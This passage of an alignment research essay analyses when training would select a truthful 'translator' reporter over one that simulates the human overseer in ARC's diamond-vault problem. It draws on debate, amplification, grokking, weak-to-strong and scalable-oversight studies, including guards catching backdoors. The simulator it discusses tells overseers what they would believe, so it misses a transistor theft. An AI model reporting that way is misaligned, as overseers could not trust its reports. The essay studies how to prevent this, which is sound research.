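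The author argued that designers can use this much computation per label because they don't need many high-quality labels to rule out bad reporters. The author expected that designers could have "really giant ratios between our compute and the compute of the model". However, the author called the contrast with description length a matter of degree and did not hold strong views about it.

Another reader asked how much compute the helpers would have compared with the vault's own AI. The reply was that this depends on how many labels the reporter needs, but the helpers might have 10 to 100 times as much computation time. If translation takes a thousandth of P, faithfully simulating an overseer who uses 10 times P takes 10,000 times as much computation as translation, regardless of the predictor's size.

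### A budget for labels

Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on the number of labels. Suppose that one run of the predictor takes $2\times10^{16}$ operations, that translation takes a thousandth of this, and that designers set aside $10^{26}$ operations for labels. Their budget is equivalent to $5\times10^9$ runs of the predictor, which they can divide in different ways:

| Number of labels | Operations per label, R | Equivalent predictor runs | R divided by translation cost |
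|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{22}$ | 500,000 | $5\times10^8$ |
| $5\times10^7$ | $2\times10^{18}$ | 100 | $10^5$ |
| $5\times10^8$ | $2\times10^{17}$ | 10 | $10^4$ |
| $10^9$ | $10^{17}$ | 5 | 5,000 |
| $5\times10^{12}$ | $2\times10^{13}$ | 0.001 | 1 |

The last column gives the factor by which a simulator must reduce the overseer's computation to match the translator. With a billion labels, a simulator that reproduced the overseer's answers using a ten-thousandth of the overseer's computation would take less computation than translation. With 10,000 labels, it would have to use less than one part in 500 million. A simulator that needed only $\sqrt R$ operations would meet even that requirement, since $10^{11}$ operations is 200 times fewer than translation takes.

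Christiano and colleagues do not estimate how many labels a reporter would need. They mention 10,000 and a billion, but only as examples in a discussion of label errors. They expect that the number could be large, because the hardest cases are those in which an honest reporter is complex compared with the predictor. The cases that most need labels made with a lot of computation may therefore leave the least computation for each label. Reusing the predictor's parameters could help by letting the reporter learn faster, but they warn that this might also make simulation easier to learn.

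Designers could combine low-compute labels with high-compute ones. Suppose they use half the computing budget for a billion low-compute labels and half for 10,000 high-compute labels, with 250,000 predictor runs for each high-compute label. Only about one label in 100,000 is then high-compute, so a simulator that gets all of those wrong adds $10^{-5}$ to its average loss. If the simulator uses very little computation, the translator has the lower total only when the speed penalty $\lambda$ is below $5\times10^{-19}$ per operation. Designers could allow a higher penalty by giving the high-compute labels more weight in the loss.

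Nothing forces the number of runs per label to fall as the predictor grows. Training a network on one input takes roughly as much computation as three ordinary runs, since the network has to compute its forecast and then work out how to adjust its parameters. If designers train the predictor on $D$ inputs and spend a fraction $f$ of that computation on $N$ labels, then

$$\frac{R}{P}=\frac{3fD}{N}$$

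With a hundred billion inputs, ten million labels and $f$ at 1%, which is small enough to keep training competitive, the computation available for each label equals 300 runs of the predictor. The predictor's size cancels out of this figure, so a larger predictor leaves it unchanged unless the number of labels required grows faster than the number of inputs.

### How a limited judge can use a large computation

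Nobody can read 500,000 predictor runs' worth of reasoning, so most of it has to affect the label through AI assistants. In *debate*, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person judges between them. Suppose the camera's software has run for $10^{15}$ steps, and the debaters disagree about what its memory now contains. One debater states what the memory contained halfway through, and the other says whether that is correct. If they agree, their dispute is about the second half of the run, and otherwise it is about the first. They keep halving the disputed part, and after 50 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check against the software's instructions.

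If one debater lies about the final contents, an honest opponent can always find the half that contains an error. The opponent has to know the true contents at each midpoint, which takes about $10^{15}$ steps to compute, while the judge checks only one step. R includes the debaters' work, so it can be very large even though the judge does little. A simulator with no faster way to find the final contents would also need $10^{15}$ steps, about 50 times the computation that translation takes in the budget above.

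A theorem in complexity theory applies to a judge whose working time grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. With two perfect debaters, this judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with *memory* limited in the same way, even if the computer would need exponentially more time. If a debate has 16 turns and ten possible statements at each turn, there are $10^{16}$ possible debates, but the judge needs to hear only one. The debater with the right answer can always choose a statement that keeps a winning position, so under perfect play the verdict is the same as if the judge had examined every possible debate.

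The theorem requires that the question can be reduced to a point that decides the debate, and that the judge be right about that point. Questions about the contents of a computer's memory are easy to reduce to such a point, because both debaters accept the same instructions. It is less clear that questions about a diamond can be reduced this way, because people may not know every way someone could steal it.

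The assumption of perfect debaters is even more demanding. A dishonest debater might offer an argument with a million plausible steps and one subtle flaw. The honest debater has no record of correct steps to compare it with, and may need more computation to find the flaw than the designers have allowed. In that case, the judge would hear no good objection. The theorem shows that a judge's limited time need not restrict what a label can depend on, but it doesn't guarantee that debaters limited to 500,000 predictor runs will reach the right answer.

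Real models are also unevenly matched. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models play four games in which a guard tries to catch an opponent that may be more capable. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time. They used the results to calculate how well a chain of overseers would work if each trusted model checked a stronger one, which then became the next overseer.

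For a total gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated a success rate of 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game about finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% in finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game where the guard tries to prevent escalation. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Adding intermediate overseers narrows the gap at each step but adds another chance of failure, so they calculated the best number of steps for each game.

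These estimates are relevant to whether designers could trust the assistants. They do not test the theorem, because the models in the games were far from perfect players. Christiano and colleagues assume that techniques such as debate produce assistants that honestly describe what they find, as well as their abilities and resources allow. They acknowledge that there may be no safe way to train such assistants, but they make the assumption because the difficulties Christiano considers most severe arise even if it is true. In practice, searching a camera's software for flaws is a lot like searching code for backdoors, where the estimated success rate was only 10%.

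*Amplification* spreads the work over many smaller questions. A person splits a question into parts, gives each part to an assistant and combines the answers, and the assistants can split their parts in the same way. With ten parts per split and five levels of splitting, there are

$$1+10+10^2+10^3+10^4+10^5=111{,}111$$

questions in total, but the person at the top reads only ten answers. If each question takes one predictor run, the whole tree fits within the 500,000 runs available for each of 10,000 labels. A sixth level would not fit. With a billion labels and five runs for each, designers could not afford even a single split into ten parts.

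Amplification usually involves training an assistant to give the whole tree's answer in a single run, then using that assistant in the next tree. This saves computation, but a successful assistant is also a fast simulator of the tree.

A large tree can also make labels less accurate. If every answer matters and nobody corrects mistakes further up, keeping the final label's error rate below one in a billion requires an error rate below about one in $10^{14}$ on each of the 111,111 questions. Checks could greatly relax this requirement, but they would use part of the same budget. Any remaining predictable mistakes would favour the simulator.

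### Gradient descent against science

An overseer with far more computation than the predictor might still not know what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues point out that this is because gradient descent may find a particular fact more efficiently than assisted science does. Suppose the predictor learns during ordinary training how transistors fail, while assisted science would need $10^{27}$ operations to discover the same physics. This is ten times the label budget, so no label could depend on the discovery, and a simulator could match every label and still miss the transistor attack.

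Research also does little to increase the running time of simulation. An overseer has to discover a fact only once, and a simulator can then store it in its parameters. If $10^{25}$ operations of research produced a one-page theory, a simulator could store the page instead of repeating the research for each scene. To make simulation slow, designers need computation that the overseer repeats for every question, so teaching the overseer new physics adds little to the protection that a speed penalty provides.

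Christiano and colleagues also consider using imitative generalization to skip the research. This would involve searching for the changes to people's picture of the world that most improve their forecasts of the film. People would then adopt the changes, operate the vault and label the scenes. But the best picture for forecasting might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could forecast what the camera would show but might not know how to say whether the diamond was still there.

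Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our universe, along with a viewer that shows us walking around in it. Working out the code by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the running code to familiar objects might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once found. The researchers want to describe how people would recognise the right match for any Bayes net, even if nobody had time to carry out the procedure during training. Without such a description, people who try to label the scenes still face the problem that the reporter was supposed to solve.

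A speed penalty can benefit, though, when gradient descent finds a faster method than science has. Suppose a predictor has learned to forecast a protein's shape in one run, while the overseer's assistants can find the shape only by simulating the chemistry, which takes $10^{22}$ operations. The overseer can label the shape correctly and the translator can read it from the predictor's internal state, but repeating the overseer's work would take as much computation as 500,000 predictor runs. Even if a simulator learned the predictor's faster method and applied it from scratch, it might need a whole predictor run, which is a thousand times the computation that translation takes.

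Designers would need a supply of facts that gradient descent had made easy for the predictor to infer and that science could still discover using much more computation. Christiano and colleagues give no reason to expect this supply to grow as fast as the predictor.

### When more reasoning stops changing the label

Without an advantage of this kind, computation beyond P has limited use. If the assistants need 100 predictor runs to find an answer, a predictor using similar methods has probably not found it in a single run, in which case the translator has no answer to read. The assistants can still use the extra runs to check answers that the predictor has found, but a simulator can leave out any check that rarely changes the label.

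A simple model shows how much it would leave out. Suppose that a quick version of the overseer's reasoning takes $10^{12}$ operations and disagrees with the final label in 2% of training scenes. Suppose also that every doubling of the reasoning halves the disagreement. If each wrong answer adds one unit of loss, a simulator that reasons $x$ times as long as the quick version has a total of

$$\frac{0.02}{x}+\lambda\times10^{12}x$$

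which is lowest when

$$x=\sqrt{\frac{0.02}{10^{12}\lambda}}$$

With $\lambda$ at $2\times10^{-18}$, the best value of $x$ is 100. The simulator uses $10^{14}$ operations on each scene, whether the overseer used $10^{15}$ or $10^{22}$. Its total is $4\times10^{-4}$, half from errors and half from computation. In the budget example, translation takes $2\times10^{13}$ operations, so the translator's total is lower, at $4\times10^{-5}$. But if the predictor were 100 times as large and translation took 100 times as many operations, the translator's total would be $4\times10^{-3}$, and the simulator's would be lower no matter how much R increased.

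If $\lambda$ is lowered to $2\times10^{-22}$, the simulator does best by using $10^{16}$ operations, for a total of $4\times10^{-6}$. The translator for the larger predictor then has a total of $4\times10^{-7}$, so it wins again. An overseer who uses $10^{16}$ operations or more is therefore useful, but only if the penalty is low enough that rare disagreements affect which reporter wins. The labels also have to be very accurate, because if the overseer made predictable mistakes in more than about four scenes in a million, the translator's extra loss would outweigh its advantage.

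The model assumes that further reasoning always changes a few more labels, but the changes might stop. This could happen because the overseer has found the right answer in every training scene, or because they have considered every possibility they can understand, which does not include the transistor attack. Training on these labels would not reward a reporter for reasoning past the point where the overseer's answers stop changing.

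### A stronger overseer that still misses the theft

Designers might train a reporter on a series of overseers instead of relying on the amount of computation one very careful overseer uses. Several proposals submitted to the Alignment Research Center used overseers $H(1), H(2), H(3)$ and so on, each more careful than the one before, whose judgments eventually become correct. The reporter trains on answers from the first $N$ overseers, and the designers hope that it will continue the pattern and learn to give true answers.

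The Center objected that training might produce a simulator of $H(M)$, an overseer who is better than any in training but still makes mistakes. Suppose that overseer $H(n)$ thinks about each scene for $2^n$ hours, and that training uses $H(1)$ to $H(10)$, who think for between two hours and about six weeks. Suppose also that discovering the transistor attack would take $H(30)$, who thinks for more than 100,000 years. If all the training labels are correct, a simulator of $H(12)$ can match them all. It would detect tricks that would fool the people who wrote the labels, and so might impress them, but it would miss the transistor attack. If simulating $H(12)$ also took less computation and a shorter description than translation, training would not favour the translator.

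One way to exclude $H(12)$ is to tell the reporter which overseer $H(n)$ wrote each label and include scenes where the weaker overseers make mistakes. A simulator of $H(12)$ would then do badly, because it would correct mistakes it should have copied. The reporter would have to learn how the answers depend on $n$, and designers could then ask for the answer at a very large $n$. But the Center expects that the simplest way to fit the data would be to model how the labels were produced. If no overseer could have produced a label marked with $n=1{,}000{,}000$, the reporter might treat the number as an accident and answer accordingly.

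Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried a similar method with language models. They attached a description of the evaluator to each training example, then gave the trained model a description of a better evaluator it had not seen. In one experiment, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on politically slanted articles, each with a description of its slant. When they asked for unbiased writing, 64.8% of the responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions and 49.4% with shuffled descriptions. The model scored 82.0% before this training, so the method limited the damage from biased data but did not improve the model.

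In the other experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and its reward for agreeing with wrong answers depended on how suggestible the evaluator was. When the researchers described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. The method worked in six of nine runs.

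These results show that a model can sometimes extrapolate to a better evaluator than it had in training. But the models probably already had a good idea of what unbiased writing looks like and could do one-digit addition. Nobody can describe an overseer who understands every fact the predictor knows. Harris and colleagues did not compare how much computation translation and simulation need, so their experiments do not show whether better oversight would make a simulator need a lot of computation.

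Many other contestants proposed using AI assistants to improve the labels. The Alignment Research Center replied that its worst case already includes them. The simulator it worries about imitates the limit of a process in which each AI helps people train the next. The Center accepted that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to find, or might answer every question correctly. But it said that anyone relying on this would need a new argument for why the process is complex, and for how designers can ensure that the complexity matters for predicting the training labels.

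A large label budget does not show that simulating the overseer takes a lot of computation, because it does not rule out shortcuts. The debate about the camera's memory comes closer to showing this. If the final contents depend on all $10^{15}$ steps and there is no faster way to calculate them, a simulator has to do all of that computation to predict the label. The translator can avoid it only if the predictor has already calculated the contents to make its forecast.

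## Which reporter training selects as predictor and overseer grow

Even where translation takes less computation than simulation, the difference affects the trained reporter only if training favors reporters that use less computation. Correct labels do not create this pressure, so it has to come from the network's design or from a penalty that the designers add.

### Where a price on computation comes from

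An ordinary transformer sends every token through the same stack of layers once, so a speed penalty has no effect within a single pass. The number of layers still limits how many sequential steps the network can do in that pass. If each of a million steps needs the result of the one before, a network with 100 layers cannot do them all in one pass, however wide the layers are. But if both reporters fit within this limit, the architecture gives neither a speed advantage.

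*Looped transformers* can vary the amount of computation by passing results through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes research in which $k$ layers looped $L$ times came close to an ordinary network of $k\times L$ layers on many reasoning tasks. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's most advanced models are no more than about twice as deep as GPT-4. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two models from the Ouro family at different numbers of loops. Going from four loops to eight doubles the computation in the looped block without adding parameters, but on most tasks the models wrote about the same number of tokens.

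A speed penalty could charge for loops. If the reporter's weights set the probability $p_t$ that it stops after loop $t$, and each loop takes $c$ operations, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,c\sum_t t\,p_t$$

which changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. With $c$ at $10^{12}$ and $\lambda$ at $10^{-17}$, the penalty is $3\times10^{-5}$ for a translator that stops after three loops and $10^{-2}$ for a simulator that runs for a thousand.

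Designers could instead penalize the reporter for each token of written reasoning, but this would miss any reasoning it does within a forward pass. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without writing when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, so the penalty may miss more reasoning as models improve.

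If training doesn't penalize computation time, the main penalty is on the weights. Training usually includes *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of their squares. In an ordinary network, this also roughly penalizes computation, because the network multiplies by each weight about once per token. A mechanism that does $10^9$ multiplications per token therefore needs about $10^9$ weights, but it could need only $10^7$ in a network that loops through the same weights 100 times per token. Inference often repeats similar steps, so looping could let a simulator use far fewer weights, though it would still be slow.

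### A switch between two circuits

Gradient descent sometimes selects between two solutions that both get a perfect training score, and researchers have studied this closely in small networks. In *grokking*, a network first gets every training example right but fails on new ones, then gets the new ones right too after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition between two circuits, which are mechanisms inside the network that turn inputs into answers.

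Their main task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. There are $113^2=12{,}769$ such pairs. One circuit memorises the training pairs. The other treats the numbers as rotations and combines them, which works for every pair. Training minimised

$$\text{loss on the labels}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the network's weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. Once every training answer is right, the loss still falls if the network becomes more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. Together they strengthen the circuit that produces more confidence for a given size of weights.

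The memorising circuit must store each pair added to the training data, while the general circuit needs no change. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the two would be equally efficient at a critical number of training pairs. This resembles the crossover with a fixed overseer, where one cost also rises past another that stays the same.

They first tested the memorising and general circuits separately. For the memorising circuit, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. For the general circuit, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which the rotation method supplied more than 95% of the output. At a given level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the general ones did not.

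The researchers then took networks that had learned the general circuit from all the pairs and continued training them on a small subset. Although the subset was consistent with what the networks had already learned, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero when the subset was below the critical size. Accuracy on the training pairs stayed at 100%. Changing the strength of weight decay did not affect the critical size. This is expected if both circuits fit the labels equally well, since even a weak penalty can then decide between them.

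This is good evidence that a cost penalty can determine which solution training selects, and that the selection can reverse without showing in the training score. It also shows that a network can switch after it has already learned the better solution. A reporter that began as a translator could become a simulator in the same way once the predictor passed the crossover.

The more efficient solution may take a long time to appear. In one run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, the network had perfect training accuracy by step 200 but did not do well on new pairs until about step 6,000. If a translator were more efficient than a simulator but slower to learn, designers who stopped training as soon as the reporter matched every label would get the simulator.

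Training may also settle on a mixture. Varma and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which a circuit producing output of strength $w$ needs weights $w^{1/\kappa}$ times as large as it needs for output of strength 1, where $\kappa$ is roughly the number of layers. They proved that the best division can give all the output to the more efficient circuit or leave some for the other, depending on $\kappa$. For example, if one circuit needs weights twice as large as the other for the same output, minimising the sum of the squared weight sizes gives the more efficient circuit 80% of the output when $\kappa$ is 1 and all of it when $\kappa$ is 3. In that case, a network that starts with the less efficient circuit may get stuck, because shifting a little of the output to the other circuit raises the sum at first.

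The researchers looked for mixtures in 200 runs, using ten random starting points for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above the estimated critical size. At least six runs ended with middling accuracy on new pairs, including one they show in detail that reached 83%. The efficiency of the general circuit depended considerably on the starting weights.

If reporters vary as much near their crossover, designers could train many and treat a report of tampering from any of them as a warning. Even if only one reporter in 20 were a translator, a set of 100 would include at least one about 99.4% of the time. The designers would also have to handle false alarms from the other reporters. The Alignment Research Center notes that a set of reporters helps only if it includes a translator, and that requiring the reporters to agree may favour simulators.

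These results may not apply to reporters. The experiments penalised the size of the weights, so they give no direct evidence about running time. Varma and colleagues also acknowledge that the sharp switch depends on having no circuits between the memorising and general ones. A reporter could use many shortcuts between full simulation and full translation, so it might change gradually, or settle on a method that needs less computation than either. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, which suggests that factors other than weight decay affect which circuit gradient descent selects.

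### Students that copy a weaker teacher

In the grokking runs, all the labels were correct. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a strong model trained on a weak model's labels would copy the weak model's mistakes, and discussed the overseer simulator as one way this training could go wrong.

They used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. A small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples. A larger model, the student, trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

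$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap between them, while a student that imitates the supervisor perfectly stays at 60% and recovers none of it.

The results varied widely between tasks. On 22 sets of language questions, the typical recovery was always above 20%, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

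In many cases, students agreed with the supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. For example, if a supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a student agrees with it on 80%, the student must have copied at least a third of the mistakes, even if it agreed on every question the supervisor got right.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes, although they had more capacity to imitate. This is encouraging for translation because it suggests that in a stronger model the right answer may be easier to find than a weaker model's particular errors. But Burns and colleagues didn't measure how much computation either strategy took, so the result doesn't show that translation took less. And on chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap.

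The experiment was also easier in one important way than training a reporter on people's answers. Pretraining teaches a language model a lot about how people think, but probably little about the mistakes of a particular small model. Burns and colleagues warned that future models may therefore imitate their human supervisors more easily. In further tests, students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. The students had also seen plenty of human work on similar tasks during pretraining, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out.

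Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, improved results on the language questions. With the weakest supervisor and largest student, the typical share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change also reduced copying. It worked less well when the two models were close in size, and it would not help a vault reporter that was confident in a simulator's answer.

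Longer training made some students worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers. In the grokking runs, longer training led to the better solution. The difference probably comes from the labels. If they are all correct, continued training mostly reduces the penalty, so it favours the solution with the lower penalty. If they contain predictable mistakes, continued training also rewards copying those mistakes.

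*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) put some of this on a theoretical footing and likewise recommended against excessive training. It proved that, under certain assumptions,

$$\text{student's error}\le\text{supervisor's error}-\text{disagreement}$$

where all three are distances between probability distributions. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. The result guarantees nothing for a student that matches the supervisor exactly. Nor does disagreement by itself show that a reporter has learned to translate, since the assumptions may not hold for questions about the vault.

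### Three ways for both sides to grow

Suppose training selects the reporter that needs less computation, translation takes a thousandth of P, and a simulator has to repeat all R of the overseer's operations. Which reporter training selects for large predictors then depends on how fast R grows.

If R is a fixed share of P, the comparison stays the same at every size. Simulating the overseer always takes ten times as much computation as translating the predictor's internal state if the overseer uses 1% of P. Translation takes less computation than simulation whenever the share is above 0.1%.

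If R grows only as $P^{0.9}$, the costs become equal when

$$\frac{P}{1000}=P^{0.9},\qquad\text{so}\qquad P^{0.1}=1000\quad\text{and}\quad P=10^{30}$$

and the simulator is cheaper for any larger predictor. If R grows as $P^{0.5}$, the crossover comes at $P=10^6$, which is far too small to be useful. The table gives simulation cost divided by translation cost, so the translator is cheaper wherever the figure is above 1.

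| P | $R=P/100$ | $R=P^{0.9}$ | $R=P^{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{6}$ | 10 | 250 | 1 |
| $10^{18}$ | 10 | 16 | $10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{24}$ | 10 | 4 | $10^{-9}$ |
| $10^{30}$ | 10 | 1 | $10^{-12}$ |
| $10^{36}$ | 10 | 0.25 | $10^{-15}$ |

For $R=P^a$ with $a$ below 1, the crossover is at

$$P=10^{3/(1-a)}$$

so small differences in the exponent matter enormously. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 moves the crossover from $10^{30}$ to $10^{15}$. Designers would struggle to tell these two exponents apart from experience with smaller systems. When P grows ten-thousandfold, R grows about 4,000-fold with an exponent of 0.9 and about 1,600-fold with 0.8.

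The exponent depends partly on how many labels the reporter needs. With a fixed share of the training computation going to labels, R would grow as $P^{0.9}$ if the number of labels per input had to rise tenfold for every $10^{10}$-fold increase in P, and as $P^{0.5}$ if it had to rise tenfold for every hundredfold increase.

Shortcuts make all three cases worse for the translator. When R is a fixed share of P, a simulator that always saves the same fraction of the work beats the translator either at every size or at none. With R at 1% of P, the simulator must save more than 90% of the work to beat the translator. When R grows as $P^{0.9}$, a simulator that needs only a tenth of R lowers the crossover from $10^{30}$ to $10^{20}$. A constant factor moves the crossover this far because the ratio between the simulator's compute and the translator's changes slowly as P grows.

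A shortcut whose savings grow with R does more damage. If R equals P but a simulator needs only $R^{0.9}$ operations, the crossover is again at $10^{30}$, even though the overseer has kept up with the predictor. If R grows as $P^{0.9}$ and the simulator needs only $R^{0.9}$ operations, simulation cost grows as $P^{0.81}$ and the crossover falls to about $6\times10^{15}$.

The computation needed for translation may also grow more slowly than P. If a linear map at one layer were enough and took $P^{2/3}$ operations, simulating an overseer whose R grew as $P^{0.9}$ would take more computation than translation at every size, while simulating one whose R grew as $P^{0.5}$ would still take less. At large enough sizes, the method with the smaller exponent takes less computation, but nobody has measured either exponent for a reporter that answers questions truthfully.

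With imperfect labels, training can start to favour the simulator before simulation takes fewer operations than translation. Suppose designers lower the speed penalty as the predictor grows, so that $\lambda P$ stays at 0.01 and the translator's penalty stays at $10^{-5}$. If R grows as $P^{0.9}$, the simulator's penalty exceeds the translator's by about $1.5\times10^{-4}$ at $P=10^{18}$, but by only $3\times10^{-5}$ at $10^{24}$. If the overseer makes predictable mistakes in one scene in 20,000 and each adds one unit to the translator's loss, they raise its average loss by $5\times10^{-5}$. Training then favours the translator at $10^{18}$ and the simulator at $10^{24}$, even though translation still takes about a quarter as many operations as simulation at the larger size.

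### Carrying an early translator forward

Designers might avoid the crossover by starting with a small predictor, whose internal state is easy to translate, and updating its reporter as the predictor grows. Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed doing this by training a series of predictors $M_1,M_2,\dots,M_N$ with reporters $R_1,R_2,\dots,R_N$, and penalising the difference between each reporter and the next instead of the whole reporter's complexity.

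Suppose the translator for the final predictor takes $10^{12}$ bits to describe and a simulator takes $10^9$. A penalty on total length would favour the simulator, which is 1,000 times shorter. But if designers reach the final predictor in 10,000 equal steps, each step adds only $10^8$ bits to the translator. Replacing the translator with a simulator at any step would take about $10^9$ bits, ten times as many as updating it. The Center connects this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates.

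This works only if the penalty applies to changes in the weights. In the experiments by Varma and colleagues, weight decay applied to the weights as a whole, and networks that already had the general circuit lost it when memorising incurred a smaller penalty. Starting with that circuit still helped. Those networks kept about 70% accuracy on new pairs with 800 to 1,000 training pairs, whereas a network trained from random weights reached 70% with about 2,000.

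A speed penalty that stays in force would also push an early translator towards simulation. Suppose designers set a penalty of $10^{-12}$ for each changed bit and $10^{-18}$ for each operation. Switching to a simulator then incurs a one-time penalty of $10^{-3}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for an ordinary update. The switch becomes worthwhile when translation takes about $9\times10^{14}$ more operations than simulation. For a fixed overseer who takes $10^{15}$ operations to simulate, the penalty for changed bits raises the crossover from $P=10^{18}$ to $P=1.9\times10^{18}$.

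Designers could avoid this by using the speed penalty only to train the first reporter. The speed penalty would then have to work only for a small predictor, well below the crossover, and the penalty on changes would keep later reporters close to the first. This seems more promising than relying on the speed penalty at every size.

Burns and colleagues tested a related idea, in which each model supervises a slightly larger one. On chess puzzles, going through two intermediate sizes recovered more of the performance gap than going straight from the smallest model to the largest. It helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on predicting people's preferences. Each student was trained on its teacher's labels, so it could learn the teacher's mistakes. The contest proposal instead passes on the reporter itself, which the experiment did not test.

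### When the predictor changes its method

Small updates are enough only if the predictor's way of representing the world changes gradually. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may add a completely different method of prediction. In the Game of Life, for instance, one method follows individual cells and another follows whole moving objects, and there may be no useful method between them.

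The predictor's forecasts can still change smoothly, if it averages the two methods:

$$\text{forecast}=(1-w)\times\text{old method}+w\times\text{new method}$$

Training can raise $w$ from zero to one in tiny steps. But the translator's dictionary covers only the old method, so a complete translation requires a second dictionary as soon as $w$ rises above zero. If that dictionary is much longer than a simulator, adding a simulator to handle the new method is a smaller update.

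Suppose that the penalty is again $10^{-12}$ per changed bit, and that the new dictionary takes $10^{10}$ bits and a simulator $10^9$, for penalties of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-3}$. Suppose also that a reporter that ignores the new method gives wrong answers in $w/10$ of the training scenes. Adding the simulator is then worthwhile once $w$ passes 1%, whereas the dictionary would not be worthwhile until $w$ passed 10%. By then, the simulator has already removed the errors, so adding the dictionary would not make the reporter's answers match the labels any better.

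The result may be a reporter that translates what the old method finds and simulates the overseer when an answer depends on the new method. A predictor might well learn the unfamiliar fact about transistors as part of its new method. The reporter would then answer truthfully about thefts that the smaller predictor could already detect, but wrongly report that the diamond was safe after the transistor attack.

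Grokking makes the objection more plausible, because a network that groks replaces one method with another while its answers on the training data stay the same. In a run that Varma and colleagues describe, the memorising and general circuits both grew stronger between steps 200 and 1,500, before the general one took over. A reporter trained to read only the memorising circuit would have had to learn to read the general one by the end.

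A new method could also make translation easier. The overseers in the Game of Life example think in terms of objects, so a predictor that switched from cells to objects would move closer to their concepts. Even if the predictor moves further from those concepts, the old translator might help by labeling scenes that the old method can model but the overseer cannot judge. A simulator of the overseer would get some of those scenes wrong. The labels could not cover anything that only the new method can model.

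Another way to avoid the jump is for the predictor to convert between the methods itself. It might follow most of a Game of Life grid as objects, but turn them into cells when it needs to examine a collision in detail. A reporter could then use that conversion and its existing dictionary for cells. The Alignment Research Center doubts that training would always produce such a conversion. In the cases it worries about, converting is more complex than either method, so the predictor may improve its forecasts more by using the same capacity for the new method until it no longer needs the old one.
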